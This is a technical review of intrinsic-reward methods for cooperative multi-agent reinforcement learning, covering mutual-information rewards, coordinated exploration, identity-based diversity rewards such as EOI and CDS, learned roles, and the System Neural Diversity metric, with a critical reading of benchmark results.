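In Wildlife Rescue, a team that flips a shared coin to decide whether both agents rescue A or both rescue B has 1 bit of mutual information between its agents' actions and an average reward of 9. If the coin decides between B and C, the mutual information is still 1 bit, but the average reward is 6. A team that always rescues A has zero mutual information and earns 11. Mutual information between actions therefore does not indicate which plan is better.

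Li and colleagues argue that maximising it can do harm, because strengthening the dependence in a team's current plan makes other plans harder to reach. They trained two methods that reward dependence through a shared variable, including the version of VM3-AC from *A Maximum Mutual Information Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Over ten seeds, both methods were more likely than PMIC to end up rescuing B or C. These plans are worse than rescuing A, but they could score higher on the methods' own measures of dependence.

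PMIC, short for progressive mutual information collaboration, raises mutual information on good episodes and lowers it on poor ones. It measures mutual information between the state s and the joint action u of the whole team:

I(s; u) = H(u) − H(u | s)

This measure is high when the team does different things in different states but acts predictably in each. It needs no shared random variable and no separate calculation for every pair of agents. Li and colleagues say it captures correlation between teammates, but agents that respond to the state independently can also score highly. It is better understood as showing how consistently the team's behaviour depends on the state.

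Training then works as follows:

1. After each episode, compare the team's return with its recent average and with the lowest return in a store of good episodes. If the return is higher than both, add the episode to that store. Otherwise, put it in a store of poor ones.
2. Train one network on the good episodes to estimate a lower bound on I(s; u), and another on the poor episodes to estimate an upper bound.
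3. At each step, pay the team r + α × (lower bound) − β × (upper bound), with both bounds evaluated at the current state and joint action.

An upper bound is in principle the right choice for the part to be reduced, as explained in the background on mutual information. Here, however, a network only approximates the conditional distribution that the bound depends on, so the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. The sorting rule has a useful side effect when a team keeps earning 7 at B. Its returns stop exceeding its own average, so its latest episodes go into the store of poor ones and the reward starts to push the team away from B.

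Two experiments in Wildlife Rescue test the two bounds separately. In the first, Li and colleagues trained the lower-bound network only on episodes in which both agents rescued A, then used it to guide a new team, which quickly learned to rescue A. Training on episodes in which both rescued C led the new team to rescue C. In the second, they began lowering the upper bound after two million steps for a team that had settled on an inferior plan, and the team's reward gradually rose above the baseline. These results are good evidence that the sorting matters. They also suggest that PMIC works largely by getting a team to imitate its own best episodes, with mutual information as the measure of resemblance.

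On the wider benchmarks, PMIC combined with MADDPG beat six other methods in six particle-world tasks, each run with ten seeds. In pursuit with 24 predators, VM3-AC was the only other method that learned to collaborate, and it took three times as long. PMIC also did better in two robot-control tasks, and adding it to RODE, then the leading method for StarCraft, improved results across six maps. The comparison with VM3-AC in the benchmark version of Wildlife Rescue needs care, because VM3-AC rescued no animals there and Li and colleagues attribute this to the way its underlying algorithm underestimates values. They changed that part of the algorithm for their test of inferior plans. PMIC also needs careful tuning, since its performance fell when either α or β was too large or too small.

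PMIC can only rank plans the team has already tried. If the two agents have never both rescued A in the same episode, the store of good episodes contains no example of them doing so.

### Sharing out what is new

The simplest way to make a team explore is to give each agent its own curiosity reward. Reyes and colleagues (2022) found that plain curiosity does not consistently help teams, and Schäfer's 2019 thesis found mixed results across algorithms. One reason is that agents that explore separately may all search the same places.

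Iqbal and Sha (2019), in *Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let what teammates have seen affect what counts as new. Each agent j keeps a count N of its own visits to each cell of a map and assigns the cell a novelty of fⱼ = 1/N^0.7. A cell that an agent has visited once has a novelty of 1 for that agent, and a cell it has visited ten times has a novelty of 0.20. Iqbal and Sha compare five ways of turning these numbers into a reward for agent i:

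- Independent: the agent's own novelty, fᵢ.
- Minimum: the lowest novelty that any agent assigns to the cell, minⱼ fⱼ.
- Covering: a reward only where the agent's own novelty is above the team average.
- Burrowing: a reward only where it is below the average.
- Leader–follower: burrowing for one agent and covering for the others.

If an agent enters a cell for the first time and its only teammate has been there ten times, the agent earns 1 under the independent reward but 0.20 under the minimum reward. The minimum reward therefore steers it towards places that neither has explored. The burrowing reward instead keeps each agent in the region it knows best until there is nothing new to find there.

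In each task, the agents collect treasure in a maze and share the reward. In the first, they must collect every treasure between them, so they should spread out. In the second, they must all collect the same treasure. In the third, each agent has its own assigned treasure. The fourth alternates between the first two. Scores are the number of treasures found, averaged over six runs.

| Task | Independent | Minimum | Covering | Burrowing | Leader–follower | Adaptive |
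|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All treasures, two agents | 0.14 | 1.62 | 0.13 | 1.98 | 0.18 | 2.00 |
| Same treasure, three agents | 2.66 | 1.11 | 0.54 | 1.80 | 3.00 | 1.80 |
| Assigned treasures, two agents | 1.39 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 2.00 |
| Alternating, two agents | 3.04 | 2.66 | 2.16 | 1.96 | 2.73 | 4.03 |

No fixed reward is best for every task. Burrowing is about fourteen times as good as independent curiosity when the agents need to spread out, but clearly worse when they need to converge. A designer who doesn't know which kind of coordination a task requires could easily choose a reward that worsens performance.

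The adaptive method trains a set of policies for each reward and learns from the task reward which set to use in each episode. It did best in three of the four rows. It did poorly when three agents had to collect the same treasure, perhaps because committing early to one way of exploring helps in that task, while the method has to try them all.

Three baselines without a novelty reward learned none of the three basic tasks in the two-agent maze, and one of them was MAVEN. Its reward for dependence on a shared variable gave the agents no reason to look for unseen places. Treating the team as a single agent, and counting visits to each combination of positions, also worked less well than the adaptive method. Two agents on a map of 100 cells have 10,000 combinations of positions, and most of the new ones bring the team to no new place. (Rewarding agents for being distinguishable from each other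 is another way to spread them out.)

### Opening the way for teammates

Sometimes an agent can reach a new place only if a teammate makes it accessible, for instance by unlocking a door. Wang and colleagues proposed two rewards for such cases in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (2020). Exploration via information-theoretic influence (EITI) rewards agent i for the mutual information between its current state and action and agent j's next state:

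I(sᵢ, aᵢ; sⱼ′ | sⱼ, aⱼ)

Conditioning on agent j's own state and action excludes what agent j would have brought about anyway. EITI concerns what happens to a teammate, whereas the influence reward concerns what the teammate decides to do. For example, opening a door changes where a teammate ends up even if the teammate was already trying to walk through.

A weakness of EITI is that an agent may earn it by shutting doors as well as by opening them. Exploration via decision-theoretic influence (EDTI) addresses this by measuring value instead of information. As *PIMAEX* describes it, EDTI rewards an agent for its long-term effect on another agent's expected return, including both task reward and intrinsic reward. An agent that opens a door to an unexplored room is then rewarded because its teammate stands to gain. Iqbal and Sha regard this approach as complementary to theirs and most useful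 where agents' effects on each other's circumstances are a good guide to solving the task.

*PIMAEX* puts several of these ideas into one formula. Agent j's reward for influencing its peers is

Σₖ [ α PIⱼₖ + β PIⱼₖ rₖ + γ VIⱼₖ ]

PIⱼₖ is agent j's influence on agent k's policy, and the α term is essentially the original influence reward. VIⱼₖ is the change in agent k's expected return due to information from agent j, so the γ term resembles EDTI. The β term, which is new, multiplies influence by rₖ, a weighted sum of the task and novelty rewards that agent k receives, so that agent j shares the reward from behaviour it encouraged. Influence can be negative if it is measured by pointwise mutual information, in which case agent j loses reward for discouraging an action that turned out well.

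The test environment, Consume/Explore, is a social dilemma with private rewards. Four agents each have a production line and receive a reward of 1 for every item they consume. Exploring gives no immediate reward, but 2,000 successful exploring actions raise production for everyone, and success is certain only if at least two agents explore at once. Agents influence each other by sending messages. Over three seeds, agents with any one of the three terms earned more total reward than agents with curiosity alone, and those with curiosity alone earned more than agents with no intrinsic reward.

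The β term gave the highest and steadiest returns, but agents with the α term explored the most. Under the β term the group specialised, with two agents doing most of the exploring while the other two mostly consumed, though the consumers had the better role when rewards were private. This result is suggestive at best, because it comes from three seeds in a single environment that *PIMAEX* itself introduced.

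Mutual Intrinsic Reward (MIR), from Chen and colleagues, is simpler. It pays an agent when a teammate sees something new. In one version, a network turns each observation into a vector e, and agent k receives

max over teammates j of [ min over earlier steps i of ‖eⱼ(i) − eⱼ(t+1)‖² ]

For each teammate, Chen and colleagues compute the squared distance between its latest observation and its most similar earlier one. They take the largest of these distances and multiply it by a weight that is larger for agents whose own observations are relatively new, so that agents don't give up their own exploring. They then add the result to an ordinary novelty reward.

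This formula rewards agent k for the new observation whether or not agent k caused it. For example, agent k is rewarded even if a teammate walks down an unexplored corridor by itself. EITI avoids this by conditioning on the teammate's own action, whereas MIR reintroduces some of the credit assignment problem of a shared reward.

MIR nevertheless helped in most of Chen and colleagues' fifteen mazes. It raised the best average score in fourteen mazes and lowered it in one when added to DEIR, a novelty reward based on telling whether two observations are consecutive. The largest gain was from 0.13 to 1.44. When added to NovelD, the strongest existing reward they tested, MIR raised the score in ten mazes, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. All four losses were on maps of eight by eight or ten by ten, where NovelD alone did fairly well. One of these losses was substantial (from 0.86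 to 0.60), but on a sixteen-by-sixteen map the score rose from 0.44 to 1.25. With three agents on maps of twelve by twelve or larger, no method scored above 0.11 out of a possible 2, so the hardest tasks remained essentially unsolved. The scores are each method's best across runs, which makes the smaller differences hard to interpret.

### Exploring without giving up the task

All these methods leave the designer to choose how much the intrinsic reward counts. Even Iqbal and Sha's adaptive method learns only which novelty reward to use, and its weight stays fixed at 0.1. Son and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a constraint, and their algorithm, EFXplorer, enforces it through what mathematicians call the epigraph form of the problem. For each agent i it seeks policies that maximise

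min { J_task(π) − J_task(π̂), J_novelty,i(πᵢ) − zᵢ }

Here π is the new joint policy, π̂ is the previous one, each J is an expected return, and zᵢ, which Son and colleagues call agent i's exploration budget, is a target for that agent's novelty. Because the formula takes the smaller of the two differences, extra novelty can't make up for a loss on the task. In the earlier example, the agent that earns more by never finishing lowers its task return from 1 to 0, so the first difference is −1 however much novelty it collects.

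In practice, EFXplorer makes a similar comparison at each step, between the action's estimated effect on future task reward and the novelty the agent expects to collect beyond its remaining budget. The agent learns from whichever is lower. Because the estimate includes later reward, an agent can still take a detour that lowers reward now but raises it later. EFXplorer adjusts the budget towards the novelty achieved in recent episodes that did well on the task. Task performance is guaranteed not to fall only if every action meets a strict condition, which training approximates.

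The novelty reward is the distance from an agent's current state to the nearest state it has already visited in the episode, where distance reflects how long the agent typically takes to get from one to the other.

In a StarCraft-like battle of five marines against six, EFXplorer reached a normalised return of 0.80 after 20 million steps, where 0 is a random team's score and 1 is a reference score. Weighted sums of the same rewards reached 0.31 with β = 0.1 and 0.30 with β = 1. EFXplorer's marines stayed together and drew out a few enemies at a time. With β = 1, the marines fought separately or split their attacks, and died early. In a task where eight agents must pass through a narrow corridor, the weighted sum worked well at β = 0.1 but badly at 0.02 and 1.

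The weighted sum's sensitivity to its weight varies a great deal between tasks. In two other tasks, Son and colleagues averaged its results over five weights from 0.01 to 1 and got normalised returns of 0.99 and 1.00, while EFXplorer scored 1.00 in both. They had picked these tasks because a well-tuned sum already matched EFXplorer there, so the results don't show that sums are usually robust.

EFXplorer also has its own setting, the rate at which the budget changes, for which Son and colleagues used values from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the task. In a task where four agents push a heavy package, changing this rate affected mainly how fast the team learned, whereas setting β slightly too high in the weighted sum ruined performance. Keeping the budget fixed lowered the final return in that task from 1.07 to 0.80. Training takes about 1.7 times as long as with the underlying standard algorithm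 alone, but may still take less compute than a search over weights.

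## Rewarding agents for being distinguishable from teammates

When agents that train together copy one another, their team can get stuck with a poor plan. *The Emergence of Individuality* (Jiang and Lu, 2021) gives the example of two camera agents that have to capture two moving targets, with a team reward of 1 per target. One target is closer and slower than the other, so both agents learn to chase it. They then rarely encounter the harder target, and the team either captures the two targets in turn or runs out of time. An identity reward discourages this by rewarding each agent for behaviour that reveals which agent it is. Two agents chasing the same target are hard to tell apart, so each receives less of this reward.

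### Paying agents to be recognised

The method that Jiang and Lu propose, EOI, trains a classifier alongside the agents. Every observation goes into a store, labelled with the index of the agent that made it. From this store the classifier learns to output p(i | o), the probability that observation o came from agent i. At each step agent i receives

r + α p(i | oᵢ)

where r is the team's task reward and α is the weight on the identity reward. The task reward is shared, but each agent has its own identity reward.

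The agents and the classifier reinforce each other, so a small accidental difference between agents can grow into a division of labour. Suppose that by chance one camera agent goes for the easy target 60% of the time and the other 50%. For an observation made near the easy target, a well-trained classifier gives the first agent a probability of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or 0.55. Near the hard target, it gives the first agent 0.44 and the second 0.56. The first agent therefore gets more reward at the easy target, and the second gets more at the hard one. If the first agent responds by choosing the easy target 90% of the time, the second agent's probability at the hard target rises to 0.83.

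With four agents, the reward ranges from 0.25 to 1 and the mutual information between identity and observation from 0 to 2 bits. The table shows intermediate cases where the classifier cannot tell apart agents in the same room and α is 1.

| Agents in each occupied room | Reward per agent | Information about identity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 bits |
| 3 and 1 | 0.33 for three agents, 1 for the other | 0.81 bits |
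| 2 and 2 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 2, 1 and 1 | 0.5 for two agents, 1 for the others | 1.5 bits |
| 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 1 | 2 bits |

In every row the four rewards add up to the number of occupied rooms, so the identity reward in effect pays the team for each room with an agent in it. (The predictor-based bound on mutual information would use the logarithm of the probability. The logarithm heavily penalises an agent that the classifier confidently mistakes for another, whereas the probability never falls below zero.)

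At the start of training there may be no accidental difference to amplify. If all four agents behave alike, the classifier gives each of them about 0.25 everywhere, and no behaviour earns more than any other. Jiang and Lu therefore add two regularisers, extra terms in the classifier's loss:

loss = −log p(i | oₜ) + β₁ CE( p(·|oₜ), p(·|oₜ′) ) + β₂ H( p(·|oₜ) )

The first term is the ordinary training loss. In the second, CE is the cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch between two distributions, and oₜ′ is an observation the same agent made shortly before. This term makes the classifier's outputs for the two observations more similar, so a whole stretch of an agent's behaviour tends to get the same label. The third term is the entropy of the classifier's output, and reducing it pushes the output towards a single agent even when the evidence is nearly balanced. This probably makes the classifier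 overconfident, but the overconfidence is useful early on because it assigns the agents different parts of the map almost arbitrarily, which gives each agent a reason to go to its own part.

The experiments fit this account. When Jiang and Lu gave four agents identical starting weights instead of different ones, EOI did considerably worse without the regularisers but hardly changed with them. With the regularisers, the identity reward also rose before the task reward did.

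Their main test was a small maze called Pac-Men. Four agents start in a central room that leads to four others, see only the five-by-five square around them, and share a reward at the end equal to the total number of dots eaten. Jiang and Lu added EOI to two standard algorithms, one of which was QMIX, which estimates a value for each agent's actions and combines these into a value for the team. Under QMIX alone, three of the four agents went to the same room and competed for its dots. With EOI and both regularisers, each agent went to a different room and the team earned the highest reward.

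Two further tasks required agents to do different things. In Windy Maze, two agents start at the foot of a T-shaped maze with one dot at each end, and a wind often blows them to the right. Each agent has time to reach only one end. The standard algorithms averaged a reward of 1 because both agents went right. With the regularised identity reward, one agent eventually learned to go left. In Firefighters, four agents share a tank that holds four units of water, enough to put out four fires, and can refill it at a river. Agents trained by the standard algorithms used up the water where they started and scored 4. With EOI, the agents clearly specialised, with two pumping water and the other two fighting fires in different areas. EDTI, the exploration reward based on a teammate's expected return, led to a lower score.

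In these small worlds the agents had separate networks, so parameter sharing can't explain why they copied each other. Jiang and Lu found that too large an α hurt task performance. For a 20-agent battle and a ten-a-side football game, they used a small α and reduced it to zero during training. The identity reward then affects which plan the team discovers, but the team is no longer maximising it by the end of training.

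### Separating what agents do from what they see

In its basic form, the EOI classifier takes one observation at a time as input. *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduces CDS, an algorithm that rewards the mutual information between an agent's identity and its whole trajectory τ, the sequence of its observations and actions.

The probability of a trajectory is a product. It starts with the probability of the first observation, followed by the probability of each action and of each observation that comes after it. Taking the logarithm of p(τ | id)/p(τ) turns the product into a sum:

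log [p(o₀|id) / p(o₀)] + Σₜ log [p(aₜ|τₜ, id) / p(aₜ|τₜ)] + Σₜ log [p(oₜ₊₁|τₜ, aₜ, id) / p(oₜ₊₁|τₜ, aₜ)]

The environment fixes the first term, so CDS ignores it. The action part (the first sum) is positive when knowing the agent's identity makes its actions easier to predict from its history. The observation part (the second sum) is positive when identity helps to predict what the agent sees next, even after its history and action are known. At each step CDS adds this intrinsic reward to the team's reward, with a weight β:

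average over agents i of [ β₂ D( softmax(β₁Qᵢ) ‖ p(·|τ) ) + β₁ log q(o′|τ, a, i) − log p(o′|τ, a) ]

Here Qᵢ is agent i's estimate of the future reward from each action. CDS agents nearly always take the action with the highest estimate, so their choices don't show how close the other estimates were. The formula therefore uses a softmax to turn the estimates into probabilities that reflect these differences. The distribution p(·|τ) is the average of all the agents' policies for the same history. Two prediction networks, one of which receives the agent's identity, supply the last two terms.

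Using a plain average changes what the reward measures. The exact formula would weight each agent's policy by the probability that the history belongs to that agent. Once the history identifies the agent, its next action adds no information about its identity, so the exact action part falls to zero. Over a whole trajectory, the exact information about which of four agents it belongs to can't exceed 2 bits. With equal weights, the action part alone can reach 2 bits at every step (before scaling), so it is closer to a measure of behavioural diversity, meaning how far the agents' policies differ in the same situation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption behind equal weights may not always hold. On one StarCraft map, they compared equal weights with a learned estimate of the correct weights, and equal weights did slightly better and varied less between runs.

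CDS limits difference through the structure of its networks. Each agent's action values are the sum of a part that all agents share and a part of its own:

Qᵢ(a|τ) = Q_shared(a|τ) + Q_own,i(a|τ)

The training loss includes an L1 penalty, λ Σ |Q_own,i|. Penalising absolute size tends to push small values to exactly zero, so an agent departs from the shared values only where doing so lowers the rest of the loss by more than it raises the penalty.

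Li and colleagues built a harder version of Pac-Men to show the effect. Each of the four outer rooms holds three dots, and the paths to the rooms are 4, 8, 8 and 12 cells long. New dots appear only after all four rooms are empty, so a team that ignores the farthest room soon runs out of dots. The team earns 1 for each dot and loses 0.1 on any step without one, over 100 steps. CDS agents learned to spread out to the four rooms, and EOI agents learned this more slowly. The agents' own values varied most, relative to the shared ones, in the central room and along the paths, while the shared values dominated in the outer rooms. The agents had learned to go to different places while sharing what they knew about finding dots, which is the balance the penalty was designed to produce.

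The larger tests used Google Research Football and StarCraft, with five seeds each. In football, a team received 100 for winning and −1 otherwise, with no reward along the way. CDS is built on QPLEX, a more flexible relative of QMIX, and it learned better than QPLEX, QMIX, EOI and MAVEN in all three football scenarios. It also beat them on four StarCraft maps rated "super hard", but only matched them on two rated "hard", which Li and colleagues suggest require agents to act alike.

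On one of the harder maps, six friendly units face 24 enemies and lose if they all attack together. The CDS team sent one unit away as a decoy to draw off most of the enemies. The decoy died, but its teammates had time to defeat the enemies that stayed behind, and then another unit became the decoy. This division of work is more interesting than going to separate rooms, because the decoy is useful only because of what the others do meanwhile.

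Li and colleagues removed parts of the method on this StarCraft map and in a football task. Removing the action part of the reward hurt performance least in both. Without the L1 penalty, CDS fell to about the level of QPLEX on the StarCraft map and of MAVEN in football, so letting agents differ without restraint removed most of the benefit. On the StarCraft map, a version that rewarded varied trajectories regardless of agent identity was also no better than QPLEX, which suggests that identity mattered there. Removing the agents' own value functions made CDS worse than QPLEX in football but did little harm in StarCraft. The weight on the intrinsic reward also needed tuning, with chosen values from 0.01 to 0.1 across the six StarCraft maps. The smallest was used on one of the two maps where CDS had no advantage.

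### Independent tests

Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested both methods on 21 cooperative tasks without opponents. They built EOI on MAA2C, an actor-critic algorithm, and CDS on QPLEX, so the table compares each method with its own base. Higher scores are better in every row, including rows with negative scores.

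| Task | MAA2C | EOI | QPLEX | CDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, two agents | 2.25 | 6.58 | 0.61 | 4.00 |
| Warehouse, four agents | 6.87 | 12.09 | 11.73 | 27.37 |
| Joint foraging, two agents | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Joint foraging, five agents | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Covering landmarks, four agents | −1,190 | −1,963 | −767 | −809 |
| Covering landmarks, five agents | −2,313 | −5,817 | −1,801 | −1,642 |
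| Pressure plates, four agents | −282 | −3,051 | −652 | −1,926 |

EOI scored below its base in 17 of the 21 tasks and above it in three, one of them by a negligible amount. CDS scored higher than QPLEX in eight tasks, lower in nine and the same in four. Both methods helped in the two warehouse tasks shown, where robots fetch and deliver shelves. EOI did badly in foraging, where several agents have to eat the same food at the same moment. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute EOI's inconsistency to its emphasis on individuality, which can hinder close coordination, and CDS's better record to its sharing of useful experience.

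The landmark results are the most surprising. The agents have to cover as many landmarks as there are agents, so spreading out ought to help. One possible explanation is that an agent far from every landmark can be just as recognisable as one on top of a landmark. These comparisons are not conclusive, because Papadopoulos and colleagues mostly used the settings each method's inventors recommended, without extensive tuning. α and β need to suit the task, so careful tuning might have recovered some of the losses.

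In *Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity*, Mai, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a third version of Pac-Men, with more dots in the lower room than in the other three and a limit of 17 steps. One agent can't clear the lower room in that time, so the best plan is for a second agent to give up its nearest room and help. EOI agents went to four different rooms instead. By the earlier calculation, two agents sharing a room would each have earned an identity reward of 0.5 instead of 1. Mai and colleagues designed this maze to show off their own method, which did send two agents to the lower room, but in other tasks too, an identity reward gives every agent a reason to differ from every other, even when two of them should do the same job.

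### Roles that agents can share

Roles avoid this difficulty because several agents can share one, and an agent can change its role as circumstances change. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2020) believe *ROMA* was the first attempt to learn roles by deep reinforcement learning. Each role is a vector of three numbers. At each step, a network reads the agent's observation and outputs a probability distribution from which it draws the role. A second network turns the role into the weights of the agent's own value function. Agents with similar roles therefore behave similarly and learn from each other's experience.

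Nothing so far makes the roles meaningful, so Wang and colleagues add two terms to the training loss. (These act on the networks directly, unlike an intrinsic reward, which the agents learn to collect.) One makes roles identifiable, by raising the mutual information between an agent's role and its past trajectory, given its current observation. The other makes them specialised. For every pair of agents i and j it asks that

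I(ρᵢ; τⱼ | oⱼ) + d(τᵢ, τⱼ) > U

where ρᵢ is agent i's role, d is a learned measure of how dissimilar two trajectories are, and U is a threshold. A pair can meet the condition if agent i's role also fits agent j's behaviour, or if the two agents behave very differently. The loss keeps as many of the dissimilarities as possible close to zero, so that the team has few roles and makes new ones only for behaviour that existing roles don't fit.

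On three StarCraft maps, the identifiability term made training steadier but improved performance only slightly by itself. This small gain is direct evidence that behaviour can be identifiable without being very useful. The specialisation term mattered more. Without either term, the team never won on the map MMM2.

MMM2 has three types of unit, one of which heals the others. After training, the learned dissimilarity averaged 0.96 between units of different types and 0.08 between units of the same type, so ROMA's grouping was sensible but matched one the game already supplied. A battle between ten marines and eleven enemies better tests whether roles can arise among identical units. The roles first corresponded to the marines' positions as they formed an arc around the enemy. Later, the roles corresponded to health, with the healthiest marines moving forward to draw fire while injured ones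 shot from behind.

Jiang and Lu point out that when roles are based on observations, agents that start with the same view get similar roles and do similar things, which is the copying problem again. In *R3DM*'s example, two drones facing two fires have similar early observations, so they take the same role and fly to the same fire. *R3DM* addresses this by rewarding roles for affecting what happens next.

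R3DM starts from ACORM, the method of *Attention-Guided Contrastive Role Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). ACORM groups agents by their past behaviour and trains a network to give members of a group similar role vectors and members of different groups dissimilar ones. The vector should depend on how an agent behaves and stay the same if a different agent behaves that way, whereas an identity reward pays for exactly the differences between individuals that ACORM tries to remove. R3DM then adds an intrinsic reward for the mutual information between an agent's role z and its future trajectory, given its history. The derivation splits this information in the same way as CDS, with the role in place of identity:

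β₃ D( softmax(Q(·|τ, z)) ‖ p(·|τ) ) + log q(o′|τ, a, z) − log p(o′|τ, a)

The first part rewards roles that lead to different actions. The rest rewards roles that help predict the next observation, using two learned models of the environment, only one of which receives the role. The full formula also weights terms inside these models. With three roles in a team of ten, a role carries at most log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits, while an agent's identity carries up to 3.3 bits. The reward for roles therefore doesn't encourage agents in the same group to differ from each other.

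R3DM improved final win rates by up to 20% on difficult StarCraft maps, in tests with five seeds. A newer version of the benchmark varies the units and their starting positions. On that version, R3DM's win rates were about the same as ACORM's in battles of five against five, and its lead was small in battles of ten against eleven, where all methods struggled. In one battle that ACORM's agents lost, an R3DM unit drew three enemies away from the main group while its teammates split into two parties and beat the rest.

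In the tests in *R3DM*, the reward worked as well when it looked one step ahead as when it looked two steps ahead, but it worked worse at five or ten steps, probably because prediction errors build up. The benefit may therefore come more from agents doing different things now than from long-term plans attached to their roles. Changing the number of roles between two and eight made no significant difference to final performance, although agents learned fastest with three. The designer still has to fix the number in advance, and the models of the environment leave out what teammates are doing.

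### Misleading the classifier in order to explore

An identity reward pays agents for staying where the classifier already recognises them, which can discourage exploration. Zhou, Zhang and Fan (2024), in *AIR*, use a classifier in both directions. Theirs estimates which agent produced a given trajectory τ and action u, and it affects how agents choose actions during training without changing their rewards. Agent k takes the action that maximises

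Qₖ(τ, u) − α log q(k | τ, u)

When α is negative, the agent favours actions that make it easier to recognise, as it would under an identity reward, and when α is positive, it favours actions that mislead the classifier. Zhou and colleagues argue that the agent rarely takes these actions, so misleading the classifier means trying something unfamiliar. This is only partly right, because the classifier compares an agent with its teammates. An agent can therefore also mislead it by doing what a teammate usually does, which gives the team no new experience.

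The algorithm adjusts α during training, raising it when agents are more recognisable than their recent average. On the StarCraft map with the decoys, α was positive for about the first two million steps, and the agents visited a much wider range of situations. α then turned negative, and by 3.5 million steps the agents' trajectories started close together and soon separated. Versions that kept α always positive or always negative did substantially worse on two other maps. AIR had the best results on five of six StarCraft maps, although Zhou and colleagues did not compare it with EOI or CDS. The derivation of the rule for α assumes that α is never negative, so it doesn't explain why the switch to recognisable behaviour happens when it does.

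### Four idle agents in four corners

Suppose that four agents start in different corners of a map and stand still for 100 steps. An EOI classifier identifies each of them correctly at every step. The mutual information between identity and observation is 2 bits, the maximum for four agents, and each agent receives a total identity reward of 100α for standing still.

Working can even reduce the identity reward. Suppose each agent works in its own quarter of the map but spends 10 of the 100 steps at a common depot, where the classifier can't tell the four apart. Its identity reward is then 90α + 10 × 0.25α = 92.5α, compared with 100α for staying in its corner. All four are better off working only if this raises the task return by more than 7.5α. That may be easy once they know how to do the job. But if the task gives a reward only when the whole job is finished, agents that have never finished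 it have no reason to leave their corners.

In CDS, the reward for idle agents depends on why they are idle. If they all follow the rule "stand still", their policies are identical given the same history, and the action part of the reward is zero. If each agent's rule is to go to its own corner and stay there, the action part stays positive, because a teammate with the same history would leave. Exact mutual information between identity and trajectory would favour neither working nor idling, because the starting corner already identifies each agent and the total is 2 bits either way. Roles have the same weakness as EOI, since "wait in the north-east corner" is a role that predicts an agent's future observations very well.

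A stronger measure of difference can still reward agents for differing in ways that aren't useful. Information about identity stops rising once agents are perfectly recognisable, even if they are only one cell apart. Li and Zhu (2025), in *Encouraging metric-aware diversity in contrastive representation space*, instead reward the Wasserstein distance between agents' trajectory distributions in a learned representation, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other. They report better performance than existing methods on various tasks. But agents idling in opposite corners may well be farther apart by this measure than agents working side by side.

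Rewarding distinguishability leads to specialisation only if agents become recognisable through the work they do. This depends partly on what the classifier receives. If observations include the agent's index, the classifier can use it to identify every agent and give each the full reward whatever it does. If all agents see the entire state, their observations are identical and the classifier can't separate them. Jiang and Lu acknowledge both limits. A designer could give the classifier only features that change when work gets done, such as the amount of water pumped or the number of fires put out, so that idle agents would all look the same. But this takes some knowledge of what the jobs are, which these methods were partly meant to make unnecessary.

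The jobs also have to suit the number of agents. The first two versions of Pac-Men had one room for each agent, so the most recognisable arrangement was also a good way to do the task. An identity reward gives each agent a reason to stay in its own room, because the classifier would mistake it for a teammate anywhere else. This helps keep the division of work stable, but it is a drawback when two agents are needed in one room or when an agent has to take over from a dead teammate, as the second decoy did.

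Finally, the task reward has to be frequent enough, and large enough relative to the identity reward, to favour useful differences over useless ones. Reducing α to zero during training removes the reward for idling, but it doesn't guarantee that the agents will start to work. If they have stayed in their corners until then, they will have learned nothing about the task.

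## Measuring specialisation and finding when it pays

Behavioural diversity, specialisation and team performance each need their own evidence. If each of the four idle agents has a rule to go to its own corner, their policies differ but they don't divide any work. Agents that share one policy can still divide the work if that policy sends whoever is near the river to clean and whoever is near the apples to eat. Dividing the work also doesn't guarantee a good result. In Xiang and colleagues' Clean Up experiments, a weaker group had the same split between cleaners and eaters as the best one.

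### Measuring how far policies differ

Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, measure behavioural diversity by feeding the same observations to every agent's policy and comparing the action distributions that come out. System Neural Diversity (SND) is an average of these comparisons:

d(i, j) = average over observations o of W₂( πᵢ(o), πⱼ(o) )

SND = average of d(i, j) over all pairs of agents

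The observations come from runs of the team itself, pooled across agents. W₂ is a form of the Wasserstein distance, applied here to action distributions instead of trajectories. Policies for continuous actions often output a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a single action variable, the distance is then

W₂ = √[ (μᵢ − μⱼ)² + (σᵢ − σⱼ)² ]

Suppose two agents move along a line, with agent 1's goal on the left and agent 2's on the right. Between the goals, agent 1's mean velocity is −1 and agent 2's is +1, both with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the distance between their velocity distributions is 2. To the left of both goals, both agents have a mean of +1, but their standard deviations are 0.2 and 0.5, so the distance is 0.3. If these are the only two observations and they are equally common, SND is 1.15.

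The Kullback–Leibler divergence would suit this purpose badly. If both agents halve their standard deviations but still head for the same places, the divergence between the goals rises from 50 to 200 nats, while the Wasserstein distance stays at 2.

If all the agents in a team are equally far apart, adding another at the same distance from each leaves SND unchanged. SND falls when agents duplicate each other. If a team of n splits evenly into two groups a distance x apart, and agents within each group have identical policies, then SND = xn / (2(n − 1)). This gives x for two agents, 0.67x for four and 0.57x for eight. In a navigation task with two goals, Bettini and colleagues measured 1.49, 0.98 and 0.81, close to the predicted proportions. They count this sensitivity to redundancy as an advantage, but it makes SND a poor guide to how well a team has divided its work, because eight agents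 split evenly between two roles score little more than half as much as two agents with the same split.

SND also does not indicate how well agents perform. Four agents earned the same reward whether they had four separate goals or shared three, two or one, while SND fell almost to zero as the number of goals decreased.

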